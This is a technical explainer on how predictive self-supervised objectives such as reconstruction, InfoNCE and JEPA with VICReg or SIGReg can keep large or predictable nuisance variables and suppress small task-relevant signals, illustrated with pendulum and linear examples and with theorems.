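# How Predictive Self-Supervised Learning Can Ignore Small Task-Relevant Signals Beneath Large Nuisance Variables

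## What predictive self-supervised training rewards

Self-supervised learning trains neural networks on unlabelled data. The network receives one part of an observation and has to predict another part, such as the next frame of a film or a hidden patch of a photograph. To make these predictions, it forms an internal summary of the data, which engineers reuse for a later task, such as steering a robot or classifying medical scans. They seldom need the predictions themselves. A summary that works well for prediction can still lack the one quantity that the later task needs, especially when that quantity has only a small effect on the data.

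Suppose a physicist films a swinging pendulum many times and wants to recover its angle from each frame. Each film has its own pattern of dust on the lens. The dust never moves within a film, so a network can predict it perfectly by copying it, and the pattern also identifies the film. The angle changes from frame to frame and is much harder to predict. A summary that records the dust but omits the angle can therefore do well in training and still be useless to the physicist. In *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, Gulati and Nemenman (2026) list dust on the lens, lighting and background texture among the noises that predictive training handles worst. When they laid a constant pattern of artificial pixel noise over each of a set of pendulum films, the learned summaries grouped frames by film instead of by angle.

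The encoder, $f$, is the part of the network that turns an observation $x$ into a summary. Its output, the vector $z = f(x)$, is called the representation, or latent. A predictor, $g$, takes the representation of one part of the data and estimates the representation of another. The angle is the task-relevant signal, which the later task needs but the training loss does not include. The dust is a nuisance variable, meaning variation in the data that the later task does not need. These labels depend on the task. For a technician inspecting lenses, the dust would be the signal and the angle would be the nuisance. Dust that stays constant within a film is an example of fixed noise, while changing noise takes new values in every frame. The angle is a small modulation if the pendulum is so tiny or dim that its angle only slightly changes a picture full of dust.

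### Three losses

Let $x$ be the part of the data that the network receives and $y$ the part it must predict. The oldest approach predicts $y$ in its raw form. A decoder $d$ turns the representation back into pixels, and the loss is the squared error:

$$L_{\text{rec}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - d(f(x)) \rVert^2$$

Masked autoencoders, which *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features* presents as the main rival to latent prediction, hide patches of an image and learn to reconstruct them. Language models such as BERT do the same with hidden words, using a loss suited to words. Every pixel contributes to $L_{\text{rec}}$, including those that show dust. The decoder needs the angle to draw the pendulum in the right place, so training gives the encoder some reward for keeping the angle, but that reward shrinks as the pendulum gets smaller. For example, a bob that covers 50 pixels of a 10,000-pixel frame takes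 up only 0.5% of the image.

Contrastive prediction replaces drawing with recognition. The network has to pick the true $y$ out of a line-up of $N$ candidates. The true one is the positive; the others, usually taken from other recordings, are the negatives. With $\hat z = g(f(x))$ as the prediction, $z_+$ as the representation of the positive, $z_1, \dots, z_N$ as the representations of all the candidates and $s$ as a similarity score, the loss that van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, named InfoNCE is

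$$L_{\text{NCE}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\exp s(\hat z, z_+)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp s(\hat z, z_j)}\right]$$

An encoder that ignores its input gives every candidate the same score and incurs a loss of $\log N$, about 5.5 for 256 candidates. Van den Oord and colleagues showed that $\log N - L_{\text{NCE}}$ is a lower bound on the mutual information between $x$ and $y$, the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Since the loss cannot fall below zero, the bound cannot rise above $\log N$. In the pendulum films, encoding the dust alone can bring the bound close to that limit if all the negatives come from other films, because only the true continuation then has the right dust. Encoding the angle alone would leave a higher loss, because in some of those films the pendulum hangs at almost the same angle. Once the dust has brought the loss close to zero, encoding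 the angle as well barely reduces it further.

Latent prediction does away with both the decoder and the line-up. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed it in 2022 under the name joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. The target is now the representation of $y$. Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, write the general form as a prediction error plus a second term:

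$$L_{\text{JEPA}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(f(x)) - f(y) \rVert^2 + \lambda\, R(f(x))$$

$R$ is an anti-collapse regulariser with weight $\lambda$. The encoder produces both the predictor's input and its target, so training can lower the error either by improving the prediction or by making the target easier to predict.

### Why latent prediction needs a regulariser

Without $R$, the easiest way to minimise the loss is for the encoder and predictor to output the same vector for every frame, which makes the error zero. This failure is called collapse. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), which presents a JEPA that learns from raw video to plan actions, gives it as the reason the prediction loss cannot be used alone. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) distinguishes complete collapse, where all representations are nearly identical, from dimensional collapse, where they vary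 only within a low-dimensional subspace. Reconstruction discourages complete collapse because no decoder can recover varied inputs from a constant. InfoNCE does too, because a constant encoder gives a loss of $\log N$. Some JEPAs rely on the training procedure to prevent collapse, for instance by using a slowly updated copy of the encoder to produce the targets. VICReg and SIGReg instead add a term to the loss that discourages it.

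Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, combine three terms. Invariance is the squared distance between the vectors of two views of the same image, and plays the part of the prediction error. The other two terms act on a batch $Z$ of vectors with $d$ coordinates:

$$v(Z) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} \max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(z^j) + \epsilon}\right), \qquad c(Z) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i \neq j} C(Z)_{ij}^2$$

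Here $z^j$ is the $j$-th coordinate across the batch, $\epsilon$ is a small constant and $C(Z)$ is the covariance matrix. The variance term $v$ penalises any coordinate whose standard deviation falls below 1, which keeps coordinates from becoming constant. With this term alone, every coordinate could still carry the same number, so the covariance term $c$ pushes the covariance of every pair of coordinates towards zero. Bardes and colleagues chose the standard deviation over the variance because the gradient of the variance vanishes near collapse, where the encoder most needs a corrective gradient. Their version applies the terms to the output of an extra network, which they discard after training.

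SIGReg, which Balestriero and LeCun introduced, constrains the whole distribution. Its target is the isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with equal spread in every direction. The method draws $M$ random unit vectors $a_m$, projects the $n$ representations in a batch onto each, and compares every resulting list of numbers with a standard normal distribution. The comparison, the Epps–Pulley test, measures the gap between two characteristic functions. Up to a constant factor,

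$$\text{SIGReg}(Z) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \int w(t)\,\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{\,i t\, a_m^{\top} z_k} - e^{-t^2/2}\right|^2 dt$$

where $w(t)$ is a weight that keeps the integral finite. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, a distribution that looks standard normal along every direction is the isotropic Gaussian. LeWorldModel uses 1,024 directions.

The constraint is looser with finite batches than the theorem suggests. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, used gradient descent to look for batches that pass the test while occupying only part of the space. When they confined batches of 256 64-dimensional vectors to a 32-dimensional subspace, 90% passed. Larger batches helped the test detect this collapse, but more random directions did not. A batch can therefore have a good SIGReg value despite a fair amount of dimensional collapse.

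### Collapse and feature suppression

Even a perfect regulariser of this sort would not solve the pendulum problem, because variance, covariance and Gaussian shape describe how the vectors are distributed, not what information they encode. Sobal and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, show this with a hand-constructed solution in which the encoder copies the values of the fixed noise and the predictor returns its input unchanged. The noise in the next frame is the same, so the prediction error is zero. Noise that varies enough between recordings satisfies the variance term, and if its values are independent of one another, the covariance term is also zero. The total VICReg loss is then at its minimum, even though the representation contains no information about the moving object. If the noise also follows a standard Gaussian, the same encoder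 meets SIGReg's target. The argument proves that such a solution exists, but experiments are needed to show whether training finds it.

An encoder like this shows feature suppression rather than collapse, because its representation varies richly but omits a particular feature. In *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between a collapsed encoder and a "lazy" one, and illustrate it with two balls. A white ball bounces on its own, and a red ball moves only when an agent acts on it. The agent must bring the red ball to a target without hitting the white one, so it needs both positions. After training LeWorldModel with SIGReg, they took pairs of frames and compared the distance between the two representations with the distance each ball had moved. The correlation was 0.40 for the white ball and −0.0008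 for the red one, while the representations stayed widely spread. This is only indirect evidence that the encoder omits the red ball's position, which could still be encoded along a direction that adds little to the total distance.

### Probes and effective rank

The training loss cannot show whether the representation contains a feature such as the angle. In *MotionJEPA*, Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026) trained JEPAs on simple video games and found that the loss curves did not reveal that features were missing. Nor can we find the angle by inspecting a single coordinate, and *Social-JEPA* (2026) explains why. If an encoder $f$ and a predictor $g$ have zero prediction error, then for any invertible matrix $A$, the encoder $A f(x)$ and the predictor $A\,g(A^{-1}z)$ also have zero error. Adding SIGReg restricts $A$ to rotations and reflections, but a rotation can still spread the angle across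 all the coordinates.

Researchers therefore use probes, which are small models trained to predict one variable from an encoder's representations. They freeze the encoder, run it on observations whose true state they know, train the probe on the resulting representations, and test it on new data. For the pendulum, Gulati and Nemenman had the probe predict the cosine and sine of the angle, which avoids the jump between 359 and 0 degrees. A common score is the normalised mean squared error, which is the probe's squared error divided by the squared error from always guessing the average. A score of 0 is perfect, and 1 means the probe recovered nothing.

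How powerful a probe should be depends on what the researcher wants to know. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* reports that a linear probe identified speech sounds with 64.6% accuracy and that a probe with one hidden layer reached 72.5% on the same representations, which therefore contained information the linear probe could not use. *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics from high-dimensional observations* (2026), the source of the pendulum method, favours simple probes, so that success means the angle is easy to read from the representation and the probe has not computed it. Karmann and colleagues used a six-layer probe because they wanted to know whether the information was present at all. Their choice is better for testing a claim of suppression, because a linear probe may fail only because the information is encoded nonlinearly.

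If one variable helps to predict another, a probe can infer the second from the first. In a game of Pong where the bats always follow the ball, for example, a representation of the ball alone would appear to contain the bats' positions. Karmann and colleagues sampled starting states and actions at random to keep such correlations small. They also probed an untrained encoder with random weights. In Pong, its representations gave the ball's position with an error of 0.143. After training with LeWorldModel's default settings, the error was 0.999, so training had removed information about the ball's position that the untrained encoder preserved.

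Effective rank answers a cruder question, namely how many directions a set of representations uses. Stack the centred representations into a matrix with singular values $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_d$ and let $p_i = \sigma_i / \sum_j \sigma_j$. A common definition is

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\!\left(-\sum_{i} p_i \log p_i\right)$$

Das and Chaudhari use a relative of effective rank, the participation ratio $(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2 / \sum_i \lambda_i^2$, where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal direction. They found that it stayed far below the full dimension throughout LeJEPA training. Both measures equal $d$ when the variance is the same in every direction, and both equal 32 when 32 directions share it equally and the rest have none. Between these cases they can differ widely. With one direction of variance 100 and 63 of variance 1, effective rank is about 53 and the participation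 ratio is about 2.6, so a reported value is hard to interpret without knowing which formula was used.

A low value of either measure reveals dimensional collapse, but a high value is not evidence against feature suppression. An encoder that copies 64 independent, equally variable specks of dust scores the full 64 while encoding nothing about the angle.

### The detail a task can spare

Latent prediction is meant to let a model leave out detail. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a driver, who has to anticipate the other cars but not the position of each leaf on the trees beside the road. JEPA's encoder can drop whatever is hard to predict, including the leaves. In lecture slides, LeCun (2025) criticises generative models because they must predict every detail, relevant or not. The driving example works because the leaves are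 both unpredictable and irrelevant. Dust on a lens is irrelevant but predictable, so this mechanism does not remove it. The encoder can also drop a relevant signal if it is hard to predict. Levy and colleagues observe that the JEPA objective leaves open what the representation should contain, within the limits that the regulariser sets.

In earlier work, van den Oord and colleagues assumed that the interesting features would be those that persist over many time steps, such as objects in images or phonemes in speech. Their speech results partly support this. Linear probes recovered the speaker's identity with 97.4% accuracy and the speech sounds with 64.6%, so a strong, constant nuisance variable need not remove the signal.

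Existing optimality results do not settle which features a representation captures. Balestriero and LeCun prove that an isotropic representation is the safest choice when the later task is unknown, but for linear probes the proof compares representations that capture the same features and differ only in geometry. It therefore concerns how to arrange features that have already been chosen.

Tsai, Wu and colleagues (2020) come closer to a guarantee in *Self-supervised Learning from a Multi-view Perspective*. They assume that $x$ contains almost no information about the task $T$ that $y$ lacks ($I(X;T \mid Y) \le \epsilon$). A representation that keeps everything $x$ shares with $y$ then loses at most $\epsilon$ of the task's information. Neighbouring pendulum frames nearly meet this assumption because they show the pendulum at almost the same angle. But they also share the dust. Tsai and colleagues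 prove that even the most compact representation of this kind must retain the shared information that the task does not need, $I(X;Y \mid T)$. The guarantee therefore covers an encoder with enough capacity for everything the frames share. An encoder with less capacity must discard some of it, and the loss has no term that favours keeping the angle over the dust.

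## How size, predictability and noise decide what linear models keep

A small linear example shows which variable an encoder drops when it cannot keep both. A sensor has two channels, one carrying a nuisance variable $n$ with variance 100 and the other a task-relevant signal $s$ with variance 1. The two variables are independent and have mean zero. The encoder must summarise each reading as a single number, $z = an + bs$. The variances are illustrative, and the arithmetic does not come from any published paper.

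### Reconstruction favours large variables

Suppose first that a decoder has to recover both channels from $z$. If $z$ carries $n$, the decoder can only output the average value of $s$, which leaves a squared error of 1, about 1% of the total variance of 101. If $z$ carries $s$ instead, the error is 100. Any mixture of the two gives a larger error than $n$ alone, so reconstruction keeps $n$.

Predicting the next raw reading instead of the current one barely changes this. Keeping a variable then reduces the error by $\rho^2$ times its variance, where $\rho$ is the correlation between its successive values. Even if $\rho$ is 0.5 for $n$ and 0.9 for $s$, keeping $n$ reduces the error by 25 and keeping $s$ reduces it by 0.81.

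Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which data vary most and ranks them by variance. As *Slow Feature Analysis as Variational Inference Objective* (2025) notes, Baldi and Hornik showed in 1989 that the best linear autoencoder recovers the same subspace as PCA. If its code has $k$ numbers, the autoencoder therefore keeps the $k$ directions of largest variance, whether or not they are relevant to the task.

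In photographs, those directions are often a poor guide to what the picture shows. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, computed the principal directions of the TinyImageNet photographs, removed some of them from every image and trained a classifier on what was left. The classifier reached 45% accuracy with the top directions, which explain 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% with the bottom directions, which explain only 20%. (The two sets overlap, so their shares of the variance add up to more than 100%.) On images without a background, the directions that mattered for reconstruction also worked well for classification, even with a code a fifth the size of the input. Backgrounds, finer categories and higher resolution all made those directions less useful for classification.

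That experiment shows where the useful information lies, but it doesn't show that an autoencoder loses it. The example's encoder would also keep $s$ if its code had a second number. Balestriero and LeCun make the same point about large autoencoders, whose codes can eventually hold both high- and low-variance directions, although the low-variance ones take far longer to learn. They also trained pairs of autoencoders on ten ImageNet classes, adding a classification loss to one of each pair. At the same reconstruction error, accuracy could range from 50% to almost 90%. The reconstruction loss therefore barely depended on whether the code contained the features needed for classification in a usable form.

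*Is the reconstruction loss culprit?* (2026) gives a linear case close to the example. Its models compress 20 observed values into 4. Under strong noise, a variational autoencoder, which reconstructs its input from a randomised code, encoded the noise instead of the signal. The first four principal components did about as badly, but the next four did better than a JEPA. A code of eight numbers would have held both noise and signal, though PCA does not identify which components hold which.

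### Latent prediction favours predictable variables

Now replace the decoder with a predictor that estimates the next value of $z$, and require $z$ to have variance 1, as VICReg's variance term encourages. The encoder can carry $n$ by dividing it by 10, or carry $s$ by copying it. Either way the code has the same variance, so the original size no longer matters. The best linear prediction of the next $z$ is $\rho$ times the current one, which leaves a loss of

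$$L = 1 - \rho^2$$

If $\rho$ is 0.99 for $n$ and 0.9 for $s$, the losses are 0.02 and 0.19, and the encoder keeps $n$. If $\rho$ for $n$ falls to 0.5, its loss rises to 0.75 and the encoder keeps $s$, although $s$ has a hundredth of the variance of $n$. A mixture of $n$ and $s$ is no better, because its correlation is a weighted average of the two and cannot exceed the larger one.

Neuroscientists built a similar preference into an algorithm two decades before JEPA. Wiskott and Sejnowski (2002), in *Slow feature analysis*, introduced a method that extracts the most slowly changing features from a fast-changing signal. Wiskott (2003), in *Slow Feature Analysis*, a companion paper, states the problem formally: find outputs $y_j$ that minimise the average squared rate of change, $\langle \dot y_j^2 \rangle$, subject to

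$$\langle y_j \rangle = 0, \qquad \langle y_j^2 \rangle = 1, \qquad \langle y_j y_k \rangle = 0 \ \text{ for } k < j$$

The second and third conditions serve the same purpose as VICReg's variance and covariance terms. In the linear case, the algorithm first whitens the data, rescaling and rotating them until every direction has variance 1 and no two directions correlate. This removes differences in size. It then takes the differences between successive readings and picks the directions in which those differences vary least. The method is still in use. *Parameter inference from a non-stationary unknown process* (2026) applies it to recover slowly drifting parameters from a time series.

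Wiskott argues that slow features are likely to describe the environment, because objects around us usually change over several seconds, while the response of a single receptor in the eye can change with every small eye movement. However, an irrelevant feature, such as dust on a lens, can change even more slowly. Wiskott and Sejnowski used slowness to train a network to recognise simple one-dimensional objects despite changes in position, size, rotation or contrast. Its performance fell when it had to learn several of these invariances together.

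A variable can be predictable without being slow. Slowness can be measured by the mean squared change between time steps, which is $2 - 2\rho$ for a variable with variance 1. *Predictive Coding and the Slowness Principle* (Creutzig and Sprekeler, 2008) compares minimizing this change with keeping as much information as possible about the next input, and derives the quantity $1 - \rho^2$ for the second objective, the same as the loss in the example. For linear encoders and Gaussian signals whose statistics look the same forwards and backwards in time, both objectives select from the same features, and they rank them in the same order when every $\rho$ is positive. The rankings can differ when a variable flips sign at almost every step. With $\rho = -0.95$, its mean squared change is 3.9, close to the maximum of 4, but its prediction loss is only about 0.10, because a predictor can learn to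 flip the sign.

In the linear example, a code of two numbers has room for both variables, but a nonlinear encoder can use the second number for another function of $n$. If $n$ is Gaussian, the Hermite polynomials in $n$ are uncorrelated with each other, and the one of degree $k$ has a correlation of $\rho^k$ between successive readings. With $\rho = 0.99$, the tenth has a correlation of 0.904, which is higher than the 0.9 of $s$. An encoder that only has to satisfy variance and covariance constraints could therefore fill ten numbers with functions of $n$ before including $s$. SIGReg penalises this, because $n$ and $n^2$ are not jointly Gaussian. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) connects its results on JEPA to slow feature analysis and describes another, older remedy, an algorithm that finds the slowest variable, removes all its nonlinear transformations from the data and then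 looks for the next. If the noise is fixed, as in Sobal and colleagues' experiments with a moving dot, every function of it has a correlation of 1, and there are unlimited such functions.

Ranking variables one at a time also ignores the relationships between them. Levy and colleagues warn against this omission, which matters when several variables help to predict one another.

### Noise brings size back

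Real sensors are noisy. Add independent noise with variance 1 to each channel, drawn afresh for every reading. The encoder sees only one reading at a time and cannot average the noise away. For a variable with variance $\sigma^2$ and noise with variance $\nu$, the correlation between successive readings drops to

$$\rho_{\text{noisy}} = \rho\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \nu}$$

In the case that favoured the signal, $\rho$ was 0.5 for $n$ and 0.9 for $s$. The noise hardly affects $n$, whose correlation becomes $0.5 \times 100/101 = 0.495$, but it halves the correlation of $s$ to 0.45. The losses are now about 0.755 for $n$ and 0.798 for $s$, so the encoder keeps $n$ again.

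| Case | Loss if the code carries $n$ | Loss if it carries $s$ | Variable kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| $n$ highly predictable, no noise | 0.02 | 0.19 | $n$ |
| $n$ less predictable, no noise | 0.75 | 0.19 | $s$ |
| $n$ less predictable, noise of variance 1 | 0.755 | 0.798 | $n$ |

Size matters again, but only through the ratio of signal to noise. With these values of $\rho$, the switch happens at a noise variance of about 0.81. A faint signal would keep nearly all its predictability if the noise on its channel were small relative to the signal.

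This limits a broad claim in *VJEPA* (2026), which presents a probabilistic form of JEPA. The paper compares reconstruction with PCA, and latent prediction with canonical correlation analysis, which finds the directions in two sets of data that correlate most strongly. It concludes that the latent-prediction model "will ignore the noise regardless of its magnitude", and supports this with a "noisy TV" experiment in which reconstruction and autoregressive baselines failed on high-variance distractors. The claim holds for a channel that contains only fresh noise, because then $\rho$ is 0 and the loss is 1 however large the noise is. It fails for a large nuisance that is predictable. It also fails when noise shares a channel with a signal, because the model can't ignore that noise without ignoring the signal too.

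### A signal that exists only as a difference

So far $s$ has had a channel to itself. A small modulation does not. Suppose that both channels measure the nuisance, and that the signal appears only as a slight discrepancy between them:

$$A = n + e_1, \qquad B = n + s + e_2$$

Here $e_1$ and $e_2$ are independent noise with variance 1, fresh for every reading. To isolate $s$, the encoder has to subtract one channel from the other. That cancels $n$ but not the noise:

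$$B - A = s + e_2 - e_1$$

Subtracting the channels doubles the noise variance on the signal to 2, so the correlation between successive differences is $0.9 \times 1/3 = 0.3$ and the loss is 0.91. Averaging the channels preserves the nuisance $n$ and halves the noise variance, which gives a correlation of 0.499 and a loss of about 0.751. The gap between the losses has therefore grown from about 0.04 to 0.16.

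The combination of $A$ and $B$ with the lowest loss gives $B$ about five times the weight of $A$, because $B$ contains the more predictable $s$, but its loss is still 0.751 to three decimal places. Only 0.7% of its variance comes from $s$, so a linear probe trained to recover $s$ from it would do hardly better than guessing the average.

Without noise, the difference would equal $s$ exactly, its loss would be 0.19 and the encoder would keep it. A linear encoder with unit-variance codes can therefore keep a small modulation, but the modulation's size makes it much more vulnerable to noise. The difference has a lower loss than the average only if the noise variance in each channel is below 0.4, about half the limit for $s$ on its own channel. Reconstruction favors the average with or without noise, because the difference accounts for less than 1% of the variance in the two channels either way.

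### Training favours some features before others

The calculations above compare the best possible codes. Gradient descent starts with small weights and may take a long time to reach such a code, or stop before it does. In *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features*, Littwin, Saremi and colleagues (2024) worked out how deep linear networks change during training. Their encoder multiplies its input by $L$ weight matrices in turn, and one more matrix serves as the predictor or decoder. The encoder is still linear, but the number of layers changes how quickly each part of the function grows. Their JEPA has no regulariser and relies on stop-gradient, which treats the target representation as a constant when computing the update.

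Two quantities describe each feature: the covariance $\lambda$ between its values in the input $x$ and the target $y$, and the regression coefficient $\rho = \lambda / \sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the feature's variance in the input, including noise. Here the input and target have the same variance, so $\rho$ is the correlation from the example. Their model of video, in which several images flicker independently under noise, gives the same formula for how noise reduces $\rho$. Fresh noise does not change $\lambda$, however, and $\lambda$ grows with the feature's size. It is 50 for $n$ and 0.9 for $s$.

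Let $w$ be the strength with which the encoder passes on a feature. Littwin and colleagues derived

$$\text{JEPA: } \dot w = \lambda\left(w^{3 - 1/L} - \frac{w^3}{\rho}\right), \qquad \text{masked autoencoder: } \dot w = \lambda\left(w^{2 - 1/L} - \frac{w^3}{\rho}\right)$$

The equations differ only in one exponent, but they lead to different final strengths. Growth stops at $w = \rho^L$ for JEPA and at $w = \rho^{L/(L+1)}$ for the masked autoencoder. As the encoder gets deeper, JEPA's value shrinks quickly for any feature whose $\rho$ is well below 1, while the masked autoencoder's value stays close to $\rho$. Applied to the noise-free example, with $\rho$ of 0.5 for $n$ and 0.9 for $s$, these formulas give the following final sizes in the code, meaning each variable's strength multiplied by its standard deviation:

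| Encoder layers | JEPA: $n$ | JEPA: $s$ | Masked autoencoder: $n$ | Masked autoencoder: $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 0.90 | 7.1 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 5.6 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 5.3 | 0.91 |

In a one-layer JEPA, the nuisance still dominates because nothing forces the code to have unit variance. The signal overtakes it at four layers, which does not happen in the masked autoencoder at any depth. However, depth amplifies any advantage in $\rho$, including the nuisance's. With noise of variance 1 in each channel, a five-layer JEPA ends with $n$ at 0.30 and $s$ at 0.018. The signal is still present, and a probe can scale it up again, but Littwin and colleagues expect later tasks to make less use of such small features.

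The order of learning also matters when training time is short. Littwin and colleagues generated data in which the features with the largest $\lambda$ had the smallest $\rho$. The masked autoencoder learned them in order of $\lambda$, and JEPA learned them in the opposite order. JEPA does not always reverse the order, however. When the initial weights are very small, the time a feature takes to emerge is roughly proportional to $1/\lambda$ under both objectives, and $\rho$ enters JEPA's formula as a correction that grows with depth. For the noise-free example with five layers and an initial strength of 0.001, the formulas predict that $n$ emerges about 34 times sooner than $s$ under JEPA and about 56 times sooner under the masked autoencoder. A JEPA stopped early could therefore have learned only the nuisance, even though the signal would be larger in the finished code. With ten layers this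 would not happen, because the final strength of $n$ is slightly below its initial value, so $n$ never grows.

The theory requires the variances and covariances of the features to line up along the same directions, but Littwin and colleagues expect real data to deviate significantly from this condition. They also suggest that the bias toward large $\rho$ may explain why JEPAs are vulnerable to slow or spurious features.

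A later analysis finds the same coefficient at the boundary between learning and collapse. De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Drive vs. Decay*, studied a linear JEPA whose targets come from a slowly updated copy of the encoder. They asked which features grow when all the encoder's weights start near zero. Under simplifying assumptions, a feature grows only if

$$\mu = \frac{c}{a} \cdot \frac{q}{p} > 1$$

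where $c$ is the feature's covariance between the two views, $a$ is its variance in the input view, and $q/p$ depends on the predictor and on any masking of the target. The first factor is again $\rho$. If the predictor simply multiplies its input by $\alpha$ and nothing masks the target, the second factor is $1/\alpha$, and a feature grows when $\rho > \alpha$. In the noise-free example, an $\alpha$ of 0.6 would let $s$ grow and hold $n$ at zero. With noise, neither would grow, and lowering $\alpha$ to 0.47 would let through only $n$. De Melo Costa and colleagues confirmed the predicted boundary in more than 800 configurations of JEPAs trained on tabular data. A predictor setting that prevents collapse can thus admit the nuisance before the signal.

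### Comparing altered copies of the same input

Many methods learn from altered copies of an image instead of successive frames. The alterations, called augmentations, include cropping, recolouring and added noise. Joint-embedding methods, such as VICReg and JEPA, make the representations of two altered copies match. Reconstruction methods recover the original image from an altered copy. In *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) derived exact solutions for linear models of both types and asked when each type discards the nuisance.

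In their model, each input has its own nuisance value, which both copies inherit, so it behaves like fixed noise. The augmentation then adds fresh noise to each copy. For a variable with variance $v$ and augmentation noise of variance $u$, the solutions amount to ranking variables by

$$\text{joint embedding: } \frac{v}{v + u}, \qquad \text{reconstruction: } \frac{v^2}{v + u}$$

The first score is the correlation between the two copies. The second is the same correlation multiplied by the variance, so size still counts.

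If the augmentation adds noise of variance 1 to both variables in the example, $s$ has a joint-embedding score of 0.5 and $n$ has a score of 0.99. Joint embedding therefore keeps the nuisance, as reconstruction does, unless the augmentation disturbs the nuisance more. Van Assel and colleagues represent this extra disturbance by adding noise to each copy with the same distribution as the nuisance, scaled by a factor $\alpha$ (unrelated to the predictor's $\alpha$ above). For the example, their formulas require $\alpha^2 > 0.99$ for joint embedding and $\alpha^2 > 198.99$ for reconstruction. Joint embedding thus needs extra noise with about the same variance as the nuisance, while reconstruction needs roughly 200 times that variance.

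This advantage exists only for large nuisances. In their theory, with a single signal variable, reconstruction has the easier requirement once the nuisance's variance falls below the signal's. Suppose a nuisance has variance 0.1 and the augmentation disturbs only $s$, again with variance 1. The nuisance is then identical in both copies, so its joint-embedding score is 1, above the signal's 0.5. Reconstruction gives the nuisance a score of only 0.1 and keeps the signal.

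Van Assel and colleagues proved that a linear model trained on labels learns to ignore the nuisance once it has enough examples, whatever the augmentation, because the nuisance varies while the label stays the same. Linear models trained with either self-supervised objective still need a suitable augmentation, because the thresholds remain even with unlimited data.

They also tested deep networks on ImageNet-100 photographs with increasing amounts of pixelation, Gaussian noise or zoom blur. Between the mildest and the most severe level, linear-probe accuracy fell by an average of 25.1% for a masked autoencoder, 12.4% for BYOL and 10.5% for DINO. BYOL and DINO are joint-embedding methods, so the ranking agrees with the theory, but the test is imperfect. In the theory, noise lies only in directions that contain no signal, whereas pixelation and blur also damage the object that the probe has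 to recognise.

### Rare facts in next-token prediction

Language models that predict the next token (a word or part of a word) average their loss over all tokens, so rarity has an effect similar to small size. Suppose that knowing some fact lowers the loss by 0.5 nats on one token in 1,000 and makes no difference elsewhere. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, and a gain of 0.5 nats multiplies the probability of the correct token by about 1.65.) The fact then lowers the average loss by 0.0005 nats per token, which would be hard to see in a training curve. A small or briefly trained model may learn the fact late or never if many other facts lower the average loss more. A large model may still learn it, because it has far more room than a code of one number and the fact need not displace anything. Over a trillion training tokens, the fact would help a billion times, and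 each time the gradient would reflect the full 0.5 nats. The text also fixes the tokens to be predicted, so the model cannot make its targets easier by leaving the fact out, as a JEPA encoder can.

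## Theorems on which features a predictive objective keeps

The linear results rank variables that mostly evolve independently. For nonlinear encoders, different theorems show that an encoder can reach a perfect loss by recording only a nuisance, that it must recover the signal, or that it must keep noise that no predictor could use. These conclusions differ because the theorems make different assumptions about how long the nuisance persists, how much the code can hold, and whether features help predict one another.

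### A perfect loss from the background alone

The hand-built encoder in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* copies noise that stays fixed within a sequence and omits the moving object, yet it minimises the VICReg loss. It can also minimise InfoNCE, a contrastive loss. With infinitely many negatives, InfoNCE reaches its minimum when positive pairs have identical representations and the representations spread evenly over a sphere. Because the noise is fixed, the encoder gives every frame of a sequence the same representation. If the noise is Gaussian with equal spread in every direction, scaling each representation to unit length also spreads the sequences evenly over the sphere.

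This argument shows that a useless encoder can reach the minimum, but it does not rule out that a useful encoder can reach it too. It also covers only Gaussian noise and a predictor that copies its input. An appendix to *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver et al., 2026) addresses these gaps. The paper is about training stacks of JEPAs for robot planning, and the appendix explains why training fails on robot videos whose scenes change from one recording to the next.

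They divide what a camera sees into three kinds of content. The background $b$ stays constant within a recording, differs between recordings and is visible in any single frame. The foreground $x_t$ responds to the agent's actions, possibly with some random disturbance. Distractors $y_t$ move unpredictably whatever the agent does. An encoder shows slow-feature collapse when its output depends on $b$ alone, so that every frame of a recording has the same representation. The degree of collapse is the share of the representation's variance that lies within recordings:

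$$\chi = \frac{\mathbb{E}_b\left[\operatorname{tr}\operatorname{Var}_t(z_t \mid b)\right]}{\operatorname{tr}\operatorname{Var}_{b,t}(z_t)}$$

This share is 0 at exact collapse. Slow-feature collapse, despite its name, is a form of feature suppression, because the representations can still vary richly between recordings.

The first result concerns regularisers that depend only on the distribution of single representations, not on their order in time, such as SIGReg and VICReg's variance and covariance terms. If the background varies continuously, so that no particular background has a positive probability, none of these regularisers can rule out slow-feature collapse, whatever the distribution of the noise. The encoder can convert the background into a number spread evenly between 0 and 1, then convert that number into a vector with whatever distribution minimises the regulariser's penalty,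 just as computers turn uniform random numbers into samples from other distributions. The vector never changes within a recording, so a predictor that copies its input makes no error.

A real dataset has finitely many backgrounds, but a test on a much smaller batch can't detect this. The construction fails if every recording has the same background, because the encoder's output would then be constant and SIGReg would penalise it.

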